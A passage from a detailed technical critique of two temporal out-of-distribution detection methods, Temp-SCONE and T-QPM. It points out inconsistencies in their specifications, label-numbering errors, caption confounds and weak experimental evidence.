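where L_SCONE covers everything from the previous method. The weight w adapts to the size of the drift, so a large change gets a stronger correction than a small one. In the first period there is nothing earlier to compare with, so the penalty has no role until the second.

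Suppose the value for familiar images falls from 0.92 to 0.88, and the value for corrupted images rises from 0.60 to 0.63. Then d_id is 0.04 and d_cov is 0.03, so the drift is 0.07 before weighting. If w were 2, the penalty would add 0.14 to the loss. The penalty pushes the network to raise the value for familiar images and lower the value for corrupted ones. If w grew in proportion to the drift, doubling the drift would quadruple the penalty.

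If the value for familiar images instead rises from 0.88 to 0.92 and the value for corrupted images falls from 0.63 to 0.60, both drifts are zero and the model trains exactly as it would under SCONE.

Naiknaware and colleagues also describe the penalty as applying only when the drift exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, the first example would incur no penalty either.

The second drift, d_cov, requires images known to be corrupted versions of familiar ones. Naiknaware and colleagues make these images themselves, but in deployment the wild mixture has no labels to separate snowy cars from deer. An engineer could corrupt labelled photographs artificially, but the penalty would then measure the model's response to artificial noise rather than to the changes occurring in the stream.

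### Problems in the specification

Naiknaware and colleagues report that Temp-SCONE improves on SCONE when the stream changes gradually but not when it changes abruptly, and they give a theorem relating changes in confidence to changes in error. However, their description of the method contradicts itself in several places, so it is hard to tell exactly which method produced the results.

The constraint limits changes in both directions, but the algorithm penalises only one direction for each group of images. With ε at 0.05, a rise in the value for familiar images from 0.80 to 0.95 violates the constraint as much as a fall of the same size, but the algorithm does not penalise the rise. Because the next comparison starts from the new value, a model whose value rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and then fell to 0.90 would be penalised for the drop of 0.05, even though its value was still well above where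 it began.

An unpenalised rise in confidence could be a problem for a fixed threshold, because more unknown inputs pass it when all the scores rise together. If the confidence measure rises with the scores, d_id would be zero in that case. The other drift, d_cov, might detect the problem, provided that the model also became more confident on the corrupted images.

A more serious difficulty is that the algorithm's penalty doesn't match Garg and colleagues' formula for ATC. Their formula gives the share of inputs below the cut-off, so ATC rises when confidence falls. The algorithm penalises a fall in ATC for familiar images as if it were lost confidence, which makes sense only if ATC is the share above the cut-off. The confusion arises because Garg and colleagues define ATC in their equations as the share below, an estimate of error, but in their summary describe the method as predicting accuracy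 from the share above. Either share works for their purpose because the two add up to one, but swapping them in a one-sided penalty reverses the direction of the training.

| Change in the measure | Cost | If it counts inputs above the cut-off | If it counts inputs below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 0.92 to 0.88 | 0.04 | Familiar images lose confidence | Familiar images gain confidence |
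| Familiar, 0.88 to 0.92 | 0 | Familiar images gain confidence | Familiar images lose confidence |
| Corrupted, 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.03 | Corrupted images gain confidence | Corrupted images lose confidence |
| Corrupted, 0.63 to 0.60 | 0 | Corrupted images lose confidence | Corrupted images gain confidence |

Under either reading of the measure, one part of the penalty conflicts with SCONE's purpose. If the measure counts inputs above the cut-off, d_id sensibly protects familiar images, but d_cov penalises the model for becoming more confident about corrupted ones, which is what SCONE's margin is meant to achieve. If it counts inputs below the cut-off, d_cov makes sense, but d_id penalises the model for becoming more confident about familiar images.

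The first reading is more likely. AC rises with confidence, and Naiknaware and colleagues use AC and ATC interchangeably in the same penalty, so ATC should rise with confidence too. On that reading, d_cov may be meant to stop the model from becoming overconfident on corrupted images. This would be reasonable if accuracy on those images were not improving, but d_cov applies even when it is.

T-QPM avoids this difficulty by penalising the absolute change. When the share of inputs above a threshold falls by 0.04, the share below it rises by 0.04, so the penalty is the same whichever share is measured. Naiknaware and Sekeh repeat the mix-up, since their formula for "Above-Threshold Coverage" counts inputs below the threshold, but this does no harm in their method.

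Another problem is that the pseudocode passes ε, the largest change allowed between periods, to the ATC function as the confidence cut-off that determines which inputs are counted. Suppose ε is 0.05 and confidence is the maximum softmax probability. With 11 classes, that maximum is always at least 1/11, or about 0.09. No image could fall below the cut-off, so ATC would never change and the penalty would always be zero. The smooth version would still change slightly, but far too little to have much effect on training.

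If the function receives energy scores instead, with the sign that the training algorithm uses, familiar inputs get positive values and SCONE's boundary is at zero. A cut-off of 0.05 is then almost on the boundary, so ATC would track the share of images that SCONE's detector accepts or rejects. It would be sensible to keep that share steady, although it would no longer be Garg and colleagues' estimate of error.

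The definition of temporal shift also has a reversed inequality, so read literally it excludes the changes it is meant to describe. This looks like a slip, and it matters less than the others because the training loss does not depend on the definition.

Released code could settle most of these questions, but the workshop page for Temp-SCONE links to none. Katz-Samuels and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues all published their code, but SCONE's was written before the temporal penalty existed. Code is useful in this area because sign errors are easy to make. For example, the smooth loss printed for WOODS pushes wild inputs the right way only if a learned parameter, w, is negative, while SCONE's version needs w to be positive.

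Anyone reproducing Temp-SCONE therefore has to choose the cut-off, what ATC counts and whether the penalty applies in one direction or both. The safest choice is probably to penalise the absolute change, as in T-QPM, with a separate cut-off set by Garg and colleagues' rule. This follows the stated constraint and makes the direction of ATC irrelevant, but it may not have produced the published results. In the reversed example above, it would penalise a drift of 0.07, whereas the printed algorithm applies no penalty.

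## Temp-SCONE on gradual and abrupt streams

Naiknaware and colleagues compared the ATC and AC versions of Temp-SCONE with only one baseline, SCONE. The results can therefore show whether the penalty improves SCONE, but not whether Temp-SCONE beats simpler approaches, such as ordinary retraining followed by recalibration.

They ran all three methods on two networks. WideResNet-40-2 is a 40-layer convolutional network, the design Bai and colleagues used for SCONE. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The covariate shift was either Gaussian noise or defocus blur. The unknown images came from Places365 (photographs of places), LSUN-C (cropped photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches), SVHN (house numbers) or FairFace (faces).

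Naiknaware and colleagues mention no repeated runs and give no error bars. Bai and colleagues ran SCONE three times on CIFAR-10 and reported standard errors of 0.2 to 1.1 points for FPR95 in their main results. Without repeats, a difference between two methods could come from chance variation in training rather than from the penalty.

### Gradual drift: CLEAR and Yearbook

Naiknaware and colleagues discuss one experiment on each gradual stream in detail. Both experiments use noise as the corruption, and the unknown images are Places365 for CLEAR and FairFace for Yearbook. The results appear as curves without printed values, so the table gives the paper's description of how Temp-SCONE compares with SCONE.

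| Stream and network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, convolutional | Slightly lower in early periods | Higher, with a lasting gain | Mixed, and similar in late periods |
| CLEAR, transformer | Higher | Higher | Lowest with ATC in later periods |
| Yearbook, convolutional | Higher and steadier | Higher with at least one version | Lower |
| Yearbook, transformer | Higher and steadier | Higher and steadier | Lower in early and middle periods |

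Temp-SCONE's gains are clearest with the transformer. On Yearbook, SCONE's accuracy drops early and its FPR95 is high, while both versions of Temp-SCONE have smoother curves. Accuracy falls and then recovers under all three methods, so this pattern probably comes from the photographs. The ATC version recovers more accuracy, and the AC version has steadier OOD detection.

For the convolutional network, the most consistent gain is in accuracy on corrupted images. As with SCONE, this does not show that the detector makes fewer mistakes. Naiknaware and colleagues also describe the network's FPR95 on Yearbook as lower, but in summing up those results they mention better OOD detection only for the transformer. They introduce these experiments by saying that Temp-SCONE outperforms SCONE in every period, but they also report that SCONE leads early in clean accuracy on CLEAR. They attribute that lead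 to mild overfitting. The penalty may also slow learning on new data, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Having two versions of Temp-SCONE also makes it more likely that one will beat SCONE by chance. In their summary of the Yearbook results, Naiknaware and colleagues say that at least one version beats SCONE on corrupted images. If the three methods differed only by chance, that would still happen two times out of three. The CLEAR results for the transformer are stronger evidence, because both versions beat SCONE on clean and corrupted accuracy.

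A lead that lasts for ten periods in one run is weaker evidence for the penalty than ten independent tests would be, because each period starts from the previous period's model. A network that happens to train well at the beginning can stay ahead even if the penalty has no effect.

The appendix has six more experiments on the gradual streams. Five use CLEAR, pairing LSUN-C and SVHN with each type of corruption and Places365 with blur. The sixth uses Yearbook with FairFace and blur. Together with the two main experiments, these could show whether the gains depend on the choice of unknown images or corruption, but Naiknaware and colleagues again plot the results without values and do not discuss them. Their written conclusions therefore rest on the two experiments in the table.

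Some of the images treated as unknown may also belong to known classes. Places365 includes baseball fields, soccer fields and hockey arenas, and baseball, soccer and hockey are known classes in CLEAR, so some of the accepted photographs may not be mistakes. For Yearbook, it depends on what the 11 classes are. If they describe something every face has, such as gender or age group, FairFace portraits would belong to known classes and would be an example of covariate shift.

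The experiments on gradual streams make it plausible that the penalty helps the transformer and improves the convolutional network's accuracy on corrupted images. They do not show how large either effect is or whether it would recur in a second run.

### Abrupt change: four datasets in a row

The abrupt experiments have full tables of results. The familiar images come from CIFAR-10 at step 1, Imagenette (ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet) at step 2, CINIC-10 at step 3 and STL-10 at step 4. In three experiments, the unknown images come from a single dataset throughout, either LSUN-C, SVHN or Places365. In the fourth, they change at each step, from LSUN-C to SVHN, Places365 and finally DTD, a collection of textures. Naiknaware and colleagues ran each experiment once with noise and once with blur.

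They expected the penalty to give no advantage here because it assumes gradual drift, and they report "comparable performance" for SCONE and Temp-SCONE. The table gives the convolutional network's FPR95 at steps 1 and 4.

| Unknown images and corruption | SCONE | ATC version | AC version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-C, noise | 4.2% → 17.0% | 4.4% → 20.8% | 4.5% → 20.8% |
| LSUN-C, blur | 3.7% → 16.1% | 4.5% → 19.1% | 4.4% → 18.9% |
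| SVHN, noise | 56.1% → 80.3% | 64.9% → 89.2% | 63.0% → 89.2% |
| SVHN, blur | 65.0% → 85.9% | 65.3% → 86.0% | 50.0% → 75.1% |
| Places365, noise | 51.1% → 80.4% | 51.3% → 80.6% | 47.8% → 77.1% |
| Places365, blur | 51.1% → 78.7% | 52.9% → 81.1% | 51.7% → 81.4% |
| Changing, noise | 4.5% → 88.8% | 4.2% → 89.0% | 4.2% → 87.4% |
| Changing, blur | 4.3% → 88.1% | 4.4% → 88.3% | 3.8% → 86.5% |

At step 4, the ATC version has a higher FPR95 than SCONE in all eight rows, by 2.3 points on average. The worst case is SVHN with noise, where FPR95 falls from 82.00% at step 3 to 80.32% at step 4 for SCONE but rises from 88.52% to 89.20% for the ATC version. The AC version does better than SCONE in four rows and worse in the other four, and its average is almost the same. Its best result is with SVHN and blur, where its FPR95 at step 4 is 75.12%, against 85.92% for SCONE.

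The methods always differ by less than two points in both clean and corrupted accuracy, so "comparable" describes accuracy well. It fits only some of the FPR95 rows. The largest gaps are in the appendix, while the main text shows the experiment with changing unknown images and noise, where SCONE and the ATC version are only 0.2 points apart at step 4.

The penalty cannot be blamed for the ATC version's poor result with SVHN and noise, though, or credited for the AC version's good result with SVHN and blur. It has no role in the first period, so all three methods should be identical at step 1 apart from chance. But with SVHN and noise, the ATC version's FPR95 is already 8.8 points above SCONE's at step 1, and it is 8.9 points above at step 4. With SVHN and blur, the AC version's FPR95 is 15.0 points below SCONE's at step 1 and 10.8 points below at step 4.

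In the LSUN-C experiments, by contrast, the gap between SCONE and the ATC version with noise grows from 0.1 points at step 1 to 3.8 at step 4, which could be an effect of the penalty.

Another pattern in the table suggests a different cause. In every row, two of the three methods have FPR95 values within 0.4 points of each other at step 4, and the third is at least 1.4 points lower. The third method is SCONE in four rows and the AC version in the other four, and it always has the highest clean accuracy at step 3. If the penalty were responsible, SCONE should differ from the other two in every row, since it is the only method without a penalty. The results look more as though two runs in each experiment shared some setting that the third did not, such as the starting network or the amount of training.

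SCONE itself also performs differently here than in its original tests. The table compares the two sets of results for CIFAR-10 with noise, the first step of the abrupt stream.

| Measure for SCONE on CIFAR-10 | Bai and colleagues | Naiknaware and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, SVHN | 10.9% | 56.1% |
| FPR95, LSUN-C | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| FPR95, Places365 | 37.6% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy on noisy images | About 85% | About 59% |

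Differences in the strength of the noise or the make-up of the wild mixture may explain part of this. Still, 59% is well below even the 75% that an ordinary classifier scored in Bai and colleagues' tests. SCONE is meant mainly to improve accuracy on noisy images, so Naiknaware and colleagues may have compared Temp-SCONE with a baseline that was not working properly.

### The transformer barely responds to training

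The transformer's results on the abrupt stream are almost identical with and without the penalty. No measure at any step differs by more than 0.1 points between the three methods. With LSUN-C as the unknown images, for example, FPR95 over the four steps is 72.00%, 97.36%, 99.48% and 98.88% for every method, with either type of corruption.

This agreement is weak support for the claim of parity, because there is little sign that the network was learning from the rest of SCONE's objective. At step 1, its clean accuracy is 83.16% in all 24 runs, whichever unknown images and corruption were in the wild mixture. Its FPR95 on Places365 at step 3 is about 94.7% both when Places365 supplied the unknown images from the start and when the earlier steps used LSUN-C and SVHN. Since changing the whole training mixture made almost no difference, adding a small penalty could hardly have had much effect.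 Naiknaware and colleagues do not explain why the same type of network responded to the penalty on CLEAR and Yearbook.

The detector's scores are also too poor for a useful comparison. A detector that scored images at random would have an FPR95 of about 95%, because the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept about 95% of unknown ones. On SVHN at step 3, the transformer's FPR95 is 100%, so every house-number image passes the threshold. The convolutional network does little better on SVHN at step 2, where its FPR95 is between 92.8% and 96.4%.

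### Accuracy below chance

The clean accuracies are the most informative figures. The table gives them for SCONE with LSUN-C and noise, alongside the number of classes whose label numbers match those in CIFAR-10.

| Step | Familiar images | Classes numbered as in CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 93.5% | 83.2% |
| 2 | Imagenette | 0 of 10 | 5.0% | 9.5% |
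| 3 | CINIC-10 | 10 of 10 | 75.4% | 22.0% |
| 4 | STL-10 | 6 of 10 | 47.5% | 15.7% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy. Imagenette has 3,925 validation images, according to Hugging Face, so random guesses would almost always score between 9% and 11%. An accuracy of 5% is too low to be bad luck, so the network must be making systematic errors, probably because the same label number refers to different classes in different datasets.

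A classifier outputs a number, and each dataset has its own list of what the numbers stand for. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, dogs are label 5 and trucks are label 9. In the order that the machine-learning library PyTorch uses for Imagenette, the English springer spaniel is label 1 and the garbage truck is label 6, while label 5 is the French horn and label 9 is the parachute. A network trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise every spaniel as a dog and every garbage truck as a truck, and still score zero on both classes because the label numbers differ. The other eight Imagenette classes, including tench (a fish), cassette players and churches, have no equivalent in CIFAR-10.

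The later steps fit this explanation for the convolutional network. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 in the same order, and accuracy recovers to 75.4%. STL-10 replaces frogs with monkeys and lists the classes in a slightly different order. In the order that the Galilai Group gives, six classes, making up 60% of the test images, have the same label number as in CIFAR-10: airplane, cat, deer, dog, ship and truck. If the network recognised 79% of these images and got nearly all the others wrong, its accuracy would be about 47%, which is what Naiknaware and colleagues report.

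According to Stanford University's documentation, the original STL-10 files number the classes from 1 to 10. If the experiment had used those numbers unchanged, only the labels for birds and horses would have matched CIFAR-10's, and accuracy could not have been much above 20%. The experiment probably used labels from 0 to 9.

Different numbering should not matter if a network learns the new labels before the test, even if label 0 means "airplane" in one period and "tench" in the next. Naiknaware and colleagues say they fine-tuned the network on each dataset, and even modest training on Imagenette should lift accuracy well above 10%. Either the fine-tuning hardly changed the network's predictions, or training and testing used different labels. The convolutional network's accuracies look like those of a CIFAR-10 classifier that never learned the new labels.

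Label numbering cannot explain all of the transformer's results. CINIC-10 has the same classes and numbering as CIFAR-10, but the transformer's accuracy on it is only 22%. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the images were resized or normalised.

### What the abrupt test can show

Naiknaware and colleagues intended the sequence of datasets to show what happens when the data lack continuity over time. Isolating that effect would require the known classes to stay the same while their appearance changed suddenly, but most of the classes also change between CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. In the test, a cassette player counts as known, although a classifier that knows only the CIFAR-10 classes should treat it as unknown. A good detector would therefore get a bad FPR95, because it would reject many images it is supposed to accept.

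The penalty also encourages the wrong behaviour here. A network that has not learned the Imagenette classes should become less confident when its inputs change from cats and ships to cassette players and churches, but the penalty pushes it to stay as confident as before. This could do harm, but because the harm would come from unfamiliar classes, an engineer could not infer from it what the penalty does when a camera is replaced or the first snow falls.

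The unknown images also change at each step of the main experiment. With noise and LSUN-C as the unknown images throughout, SCONE's FPR95 on the convolutional network rises from 4.2% at step 1 to 45.2% at step 2. When the unknown images switch from LSUN-C to SVHN between those steps, it rises from 4.5% to 96.0%. Much of the sharp rise in the main experiment therefore comes from the switch in unknown images, not from any change in the familiar ones.

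It is also unclear whether the four datasets form a stream. Naiknaware and colleagues say they fine-tuned the same starting network independently on each dataset. If so, the model for STL-10 was not trained from the one for CINIC-10, and the penalty would compare the confidence of separately trained models. If they instead trained one model on the datasets in order, its results on CINIC-10 and STL-10 also reflect whatever it learned or forgot on Imagenette.

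Because of these problems, the results do not establish either that Temp-SCONE is as good as SCONE after an abrupt change or that the penalty does damage. It is reasonable to expect that the penalty will not help when consecutive periods have little in common, but that expectation rests on the penalty's design rather than on these results.

A better test would go straight from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, check that the network had learned from the new data, and repeat each run several times with and without the penalty. CORe50, which keeps the same objects in every session, would also be suitable. Naiknaware and Sekeh later compared T-QPM with other detectors on CORe50, averaging their results over three trials, but they removed the temporal penalty only in an experiment on CLEAR.

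## Holding one threshold fixed and adjusting the score: the T-QPM method

Naiknaware and Sekeh built T-QPM (Temporal Quadruple-Pattern Matching) on a very different kind of model from Temp-SCONE's. Temp-SCONE retrains a whole network in each period, whereas T-QPM leaves the network unchanged and trains only two numbers, which weight two of the detector's four scores. T-QPM sets the threshold from the first period and keeps it fixed, so it can correct for drift only through the scores.

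### CLIP and dual-pattern matching

The network is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers, and image and text vectors lie in the same space. According to *TagFog* (2024), a paper on another detector, CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from websites. Training made the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

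To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a bus", and CLIP picks the text closest to the photograph. The user needs no labelled photographs. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the text and photograph vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Like an ordinary classifier, CLIP will pick one of the listed classes even when the photograph shows something else, such as a giraffe. The basic remedy, described in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), is again to compute a score and compare it with a threshold.

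The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes whose texts the user supplied. A giraffe is therefore OOD if the user supplied no text for a class that includes it, even though CLIP has almost certainly seen giraffes in training.

The baseline for T-QPM is dual-pattern matching (DPM). Zhang, Xu and Xiang proposed it in *Vision-Language Dual-Pattern Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* because earlier CLIP detectors used only the class texts. DPM stores two patterns for the known classes, one from their texts and one from their images, and compares each new image with both. A photograph of a bus should be close to the text for "bus", and its similarities to all the class texts should resemble those of other bus photographs.

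### Four scores

T-QPM starts with a text bank, which holds one vector for each known class. Each vector is an average over several phrasings of the class name. Naiknaware and Sekeh compute the bank once and reuse it in every period.

The visual side changes with time. For each training photograph, T-QPM measures the similarity to every class text, giving some extra weight to the parts of the image that resemble the class. A softmax turns the similarities into a profile of probabilities. T-QPM averages the profiles of all the bus photographs in a period to get the prototype for "bus", and recomputes it when the next period's photographs arrive.

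Suppose the classes are bus, camera and soccer, and the current prototype for "bus" is (0.80, 0.12, 0.08). A new bus photograph has the profile (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), and a giraffe photograph has (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). T-QPM compares profiles using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical profiles and larger the more they differ. The divergence from the bus prototype is about 0.01 for the bus and 0.38 for the giraffe. The visual score is minus the divergence from the nearest prototype, so the bus scores about −0.01. The giraffe scores about −0.38 if "bus" is its nearest prototype.

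These two scores are close to what DPM uses. T-QPM adds two more by assuming that every image comes with a caption.

| Score | What it compares | Role in the total |
|---|---|---|
| S_ID | Image with the class texts | Added |
| S_VIS | Image profile with the period's prototypes | Added, with trained weight β |
| S_CAP-T | Caption with the class texts | Subtracted, with fixed weight γ_cap |
| S_CAP-V | Caption profile with the period's prototypes | Subtracted, with trained weight η |

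The total score is

S = S_ID + β × S_VIS − γ_cap × S_CAP-T − η × S_CAP-V

The minus signs are odd. Naiknaware and Sekeh reason that an input is probably unknown when its caption matches a known class but its image does not. But the formula subtracts S_CAP-T whether or not the image matches, so a bus photograph captioned "a red bus" would lose more than a giraffe photograph captioned "a giraffe eating leaves". The other caption score, S_CAP-V, has the same problem. It is minus a divergence, so subtracting it adds the divergence, and the giraffe photograph gains more because its caption is less like any known class. Both terms therefore raise the giraffe's score relative to the bus's.

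The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of the prototypes. The method section defines them as average profiles, with one number per class, but the implementation notes describe them as averages of image vectors, which have 512 numbers. A KL divergence between a profile and one of those vectors makes no sense, so at least one description is wrong.

### One threshold and two trained weights

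The threshold δ is the 1% quantile of the total score on the first period's training images, so 99% of them pass. In the earlier example with mean scores of 10 and 4, this more lenient threshold would let through 25% of unknown inputs instead of 8.8%.

In each period, T-QPM then estimates how many familiar images fall on the wrong side of δ, using the smooth version of ATC given earlier:

ATC(t) = average of sigmoid((δ − S) / κ), with κ = 0.1

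Despite its name, "Above-Threshold Coverage", this is the share of images below the threshold. T-QPM computes it separately for clean images and for copies with blur or JPEG compression, and the temporal penalty is

L_TEMP = |change in ATC for clean images| + |change in ATC for corrupted images|

where each change is measured from the previous period. If the share of clean images below the threshold goes from 0.01 to 0.03 and the share of corrupted ones from 0.05 to 0.08, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty refers to the threshold that the detector actually uses.

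The full training objective is

L = L_ID + 0.5 × L_COV + L_TEMP

L_ID is the ordinary classification loss on clean and corrupted images. L_COV is the average difference between the total scores of a clean image and its corrupted copy. Training adjusts only β and η, which start at about 1.31 and 0.97.

This objective provides very little training signal for the two weights, β and η. L_ID depends on the similarities between images and class texts, which come from frozen encoders and a fixed text bank. It contains neither weight, so as written it cannot affect training. L_COV contains β, but η effectively drops out because a clean image and its corrupted copy share a caption, so their caption scores cancel. Only L_TEMP can train η, and it is zero in the first period. None of the three losses involves an unknown image, so the objective does not directly reward separating unknown images from familiar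 ones.

L_COV will also tend to push β down. Corruption usually makes a photograph both less like its class text and less typical of its class, and a smaller β reduces the effect of the lost typicality on the score. Since S_VIS is never positive, a smaller β also raises every score. The pseudocode sets δ before training the weights, so if β then falls during the first period, δ will be too low for the trained detector. The penalty has no earlier value to compare with in that period.

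Adjusting β, the penalty's main tool, is also imprecise. If familiar images drift away from their class texts, S_ID falls and more of them drop below δ. Lowering β would bring some of them back above it. But in the example above, lowering β by 0.5 raises the typical bus's score by only 0.005 and the giraffe's by 0.19. The change would most help unusual familiar images near the threshold, but it would also help unknown images. The penalty can therefore keep coverage steady while making separation worse.

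### Results over ten periods

Naiknaware and Sekeh compared T-QPM with DPM on CORe50, CLEAR100 (which has 100 classes) and the smaller CLEAR10. The unknown images came from five captioned collections, which were COCO and Flickr30K (everyday scenes), Visual Genome (scenes with detailed descriptions), CC12M (images and texts from the web) and a captioned version of ImageNet. The figures are averages over three trials, an improvement on the Temp-SCONE experiments, but have no error bars.

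The table gives the results for CLEAR100 in the first and last of the ten periods, numbered 0 to 9.

| Unknown images | DPM, FPR95 | T-QPM, FPR95 | DPM, AUROC | T-QPM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 41.46% → 47.66% | 13.64% → 20.50% | 88.33% → 84.82% | 97.37% → 95.59% |
| ImageNet | 17.95% → 23.02% | 3.96% → 7.71% | 95.64% → 94.23% | 99.03% → 98.40% |
| Flickr30K | 22.98% → 27.32% | 5.92% → 9.06% | 94.25% → 92.43% | 98.70% → 97.91% |
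| CC12M | 10.15% → 13.15% | 1.54% → 3.77% | 97.72% → 96.92% | 99.61% → 99.16% |
| Visual Genome | 44.30% → 50.89% | 12.85% → 19.45% | 87.59% → 83.83% | 97.52% → 95.87% |

T-QPM is far better than DPM in every row and in both periods. Naiknaware and Sekeh also claim that it degrades much more slowly, but the evidence for that is mixed. With COCO, FPR95 rises by 6.9 points for T-QPM and 6.2 for DPM. With Visual Genome, both rise by 6.6 points. T-QPM's rise is smaller with the other three collections, for instance 3.8 points against 5.1 with ImageNet. Relative to its starting value, though, T-QPM's FPR95 grows faster than DPM's in all five rows. With COCO, it grows by half, while DPM's grows by 15%.

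The claim looks better if the comparison runs from period 2 to period 8, the two periods that the main results use. Between them, FPR95 with COCO rises by 3.1 points for T-QPM and 5.2 for DPM. But more than half of T-QPM's total rise happens before then. Its FPR95 goes from 13.64% to 17.42% by period 2, while DPM's stays at about 41.5%. Starting at period 2 leaves out this early rise, including the change in period 1, the first period in which the penalty could act.

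In every row, T-QPM loses about half as many AUROC points as DPM, which supports the claim. But T-QPM starts so close to 100% that the same loss of separation lowers its AUROC by fewer points. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier worked example, the AUROC values for COCO would mean that the gap between the two groups shrank more for T-QPM (from 2.74 to 2.41 standard deviations) than for DPM (from 1.69 to 1.46).

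The other two benchmarks support the claim better. On CLEAR10 with Visual Genome, FPR95 rises from 23.0% to 40.5% for DPM but only from 12.2% to 14.5% for T-QPM. On CORe50 with COCO, it rises from 16.5% to 26.5% for DPM and from 6.1% to 11.0% for T-QPM.

However, the CORe50 figures need checking. Period 8 has the same FPR95 values as period 7, to two decimal places, for both methods and all five collections, while the AUROC values change. A copying error seems more likely than ten coincidences. Both detectors also get worse almost steadily from session to session, which is surprising because CORe50's sessions differ in background and lighting without drifting in any particular direction.

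T-QPM leads DPM from the start. With CLEAR100 and COCO, its lead is 27.8 points in period 0 and 27.2 points in period 9. In period 0 the temporal penalty is zero and there are no earlier prototypes that could be out of date, so the handling of time does not explain T-QPM's large lead.

After period 0, fresh prototypes could also contribute to T-QPM's advantage over DPM. Naiknaware and Sekeh present them as one of T-QPM's additions to DPM but do not say whether they refreshed DPM's visual pattern each period. If they left it unchanged, part of DPM's decline comes from comparing new photographs with old ones, and recomputing the pattern each period would fix that without any regularisation penalty.

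### Which images had captions?

The captions are the obvious possible explanation for T-QPM's lead. Naiknaware and Sekeh used CLEAR100 and COCO to test several values of γ_cap, the weight on the match between the caption and the class texts.

| γ_cap | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.40% |
| 0.05 | 91.50% |
| 0.10 | 96.32% |
| 0.20 | 94.60% |
| 0.50 | 89.80% |

The best value, 96.32%, matches T-QPM's average over the ten periods for the same pair of datasets, so these figures are probably ten-period averages too. DPM, the baseline, averages 86.90%, so without this caption term T-QPM does slightly worse than DPM, even with its other caption score, its fresh prototypes and its training. If Naiknaware and Sekeh chose γ_cap from these results, they tuned it on the same unknown images they used in the test.

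As the bus and giraffe example showed, the term should harm detection if familiar and unknown images both have suitable captions. It would help if only the unknown images had suitable captions, because each giraffe would then lose points for its caption, whatever the caption contained, while the buses would lose nothing.

Naiknaware and Sekeh say they took the unknown images from captioned collections because T-QPM needs pairs of images and captions. They report loading COCO's captions from disk and picking one of the available captions at random for each Flickr30K image. For CLEAR and CORe50, they name no source of captions and define the training data as images with class labels. Yet T-QPM needs the total score of those training images to set δ and compute the temporal penalty, so it must have used something in place of the captions.

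The results on CLEAR10 are another reason for suspicion. Its known classes include buses, computers and baseball, all of which are common in COCO. Unless someone removed those images, which Naiknaware and Sekeh do not mention, a good detector should accept many of them, which would worsen its FPR95. DPM's FPR95 in period 2 is 8.61%, and some of those errors are probably photographs of real buses and baseball games. T-QPM's is 0.89%, so it must reject nearly all the buses from COCO while accepting 95% of the familiar images from CLEAR10. Subtracting points for a caption that mentions a bus would have this effect, provided the buses in CLEAR10 had no such captions.

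AUROC falls to 89.80% when γ_cap rises above 0.10, which should not happen if a missing caption counted as zero. A larger γ_cap would then keep lowering the scores of unknown images and leave those of familiar images unchanged. The familiar images may instead have had some placeholder text, which would still give the two groups different kinds of caption.

It is uncertain whether the familiar images had captions, but they probably had none comparable to those of the unknown images. If so, the comparison with DPM is confounded, because T-QPM could partly tell the two groups apart by which dataset an image came from. That clue would be missing in a deployed system, where the same camera captures familiar and unknown objects. A fair test would give T-QPM captions generated by one model for every image, familiar and unknown.

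Even then, the second caption score might contribute little. Naiknaware and Sekeh set the softmax temperature to 1.0. Caption similarities are cosines and lie between −1 and 1, so with 100 classes the softmax could give no class more than about 7%. Every caption would have a nearly flat profile, whatever it described.

### Removing the temporal penalty

The captions complicate the comparison between T-QPM and DPM, but matter less when comparing T-QPM with and without the temporal penalty. Naiknaware and Sekeh ran this second comparison on CLEAR100 with COCO, along with others that removed a different loss.

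| Losses used in training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10.28% | 97.81% |
| All except the temporal penalty | 24.92% | 95.71% |
| All except the classification loss | 21.72% | 93.01% |
| All except the clean–corrupted loss | 19.62% | 96.41% |
| All except the OOD loss | 16.82% | 96.91% |
| Classification loss alone | 24.12% | 91.91% |

Removing the temporal penalty raises FPR95 from 10.28% to 24.92%, a larger increase than removing any other component causes. Taken at face value, this would be the best evidence so far that temporal regularisation helps a detector, and far clearer than anything in the Temp-SCONE experiments.

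The table lists four losses, but the stated objective has only three. Naiknaware and Sekeh do not define the fourth, the OOD loss. A loss with that name would normally train the detector on examples of unknown images, as Outlier Exposure does. That would conflict with their statement that they used the OOD datasets only for testing.

The full model in this table also differs from the one in the main results. Its FPR95 is 10.28%, which can't be an average of the main results for the same datasets, where T-QPM scores 17.42% in period 2 and 13.64% in its best period. The row without the OOD loss, at 16.82%, is much closer to T-QPM's ten-period average of 17.92%. It also has the same three losses as the stated objective, so it is probably the nearest match to T-QPM as described. The table has no row that removes the temporal penalty from that version, so the penalty's effect on T-QPM itself is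 unknown.

The classification loss contains neither of the trained weights, β and η, so removing it should change nothing, but FPR95 doubles to 21.72%. The experiments must therefore have trained something besides β and η, or used a different loss from the one described. In describing the training procedure, Naiknaware and Sekeh refer several times to a "projection module" that adapts to each period, but their method does not contain one.

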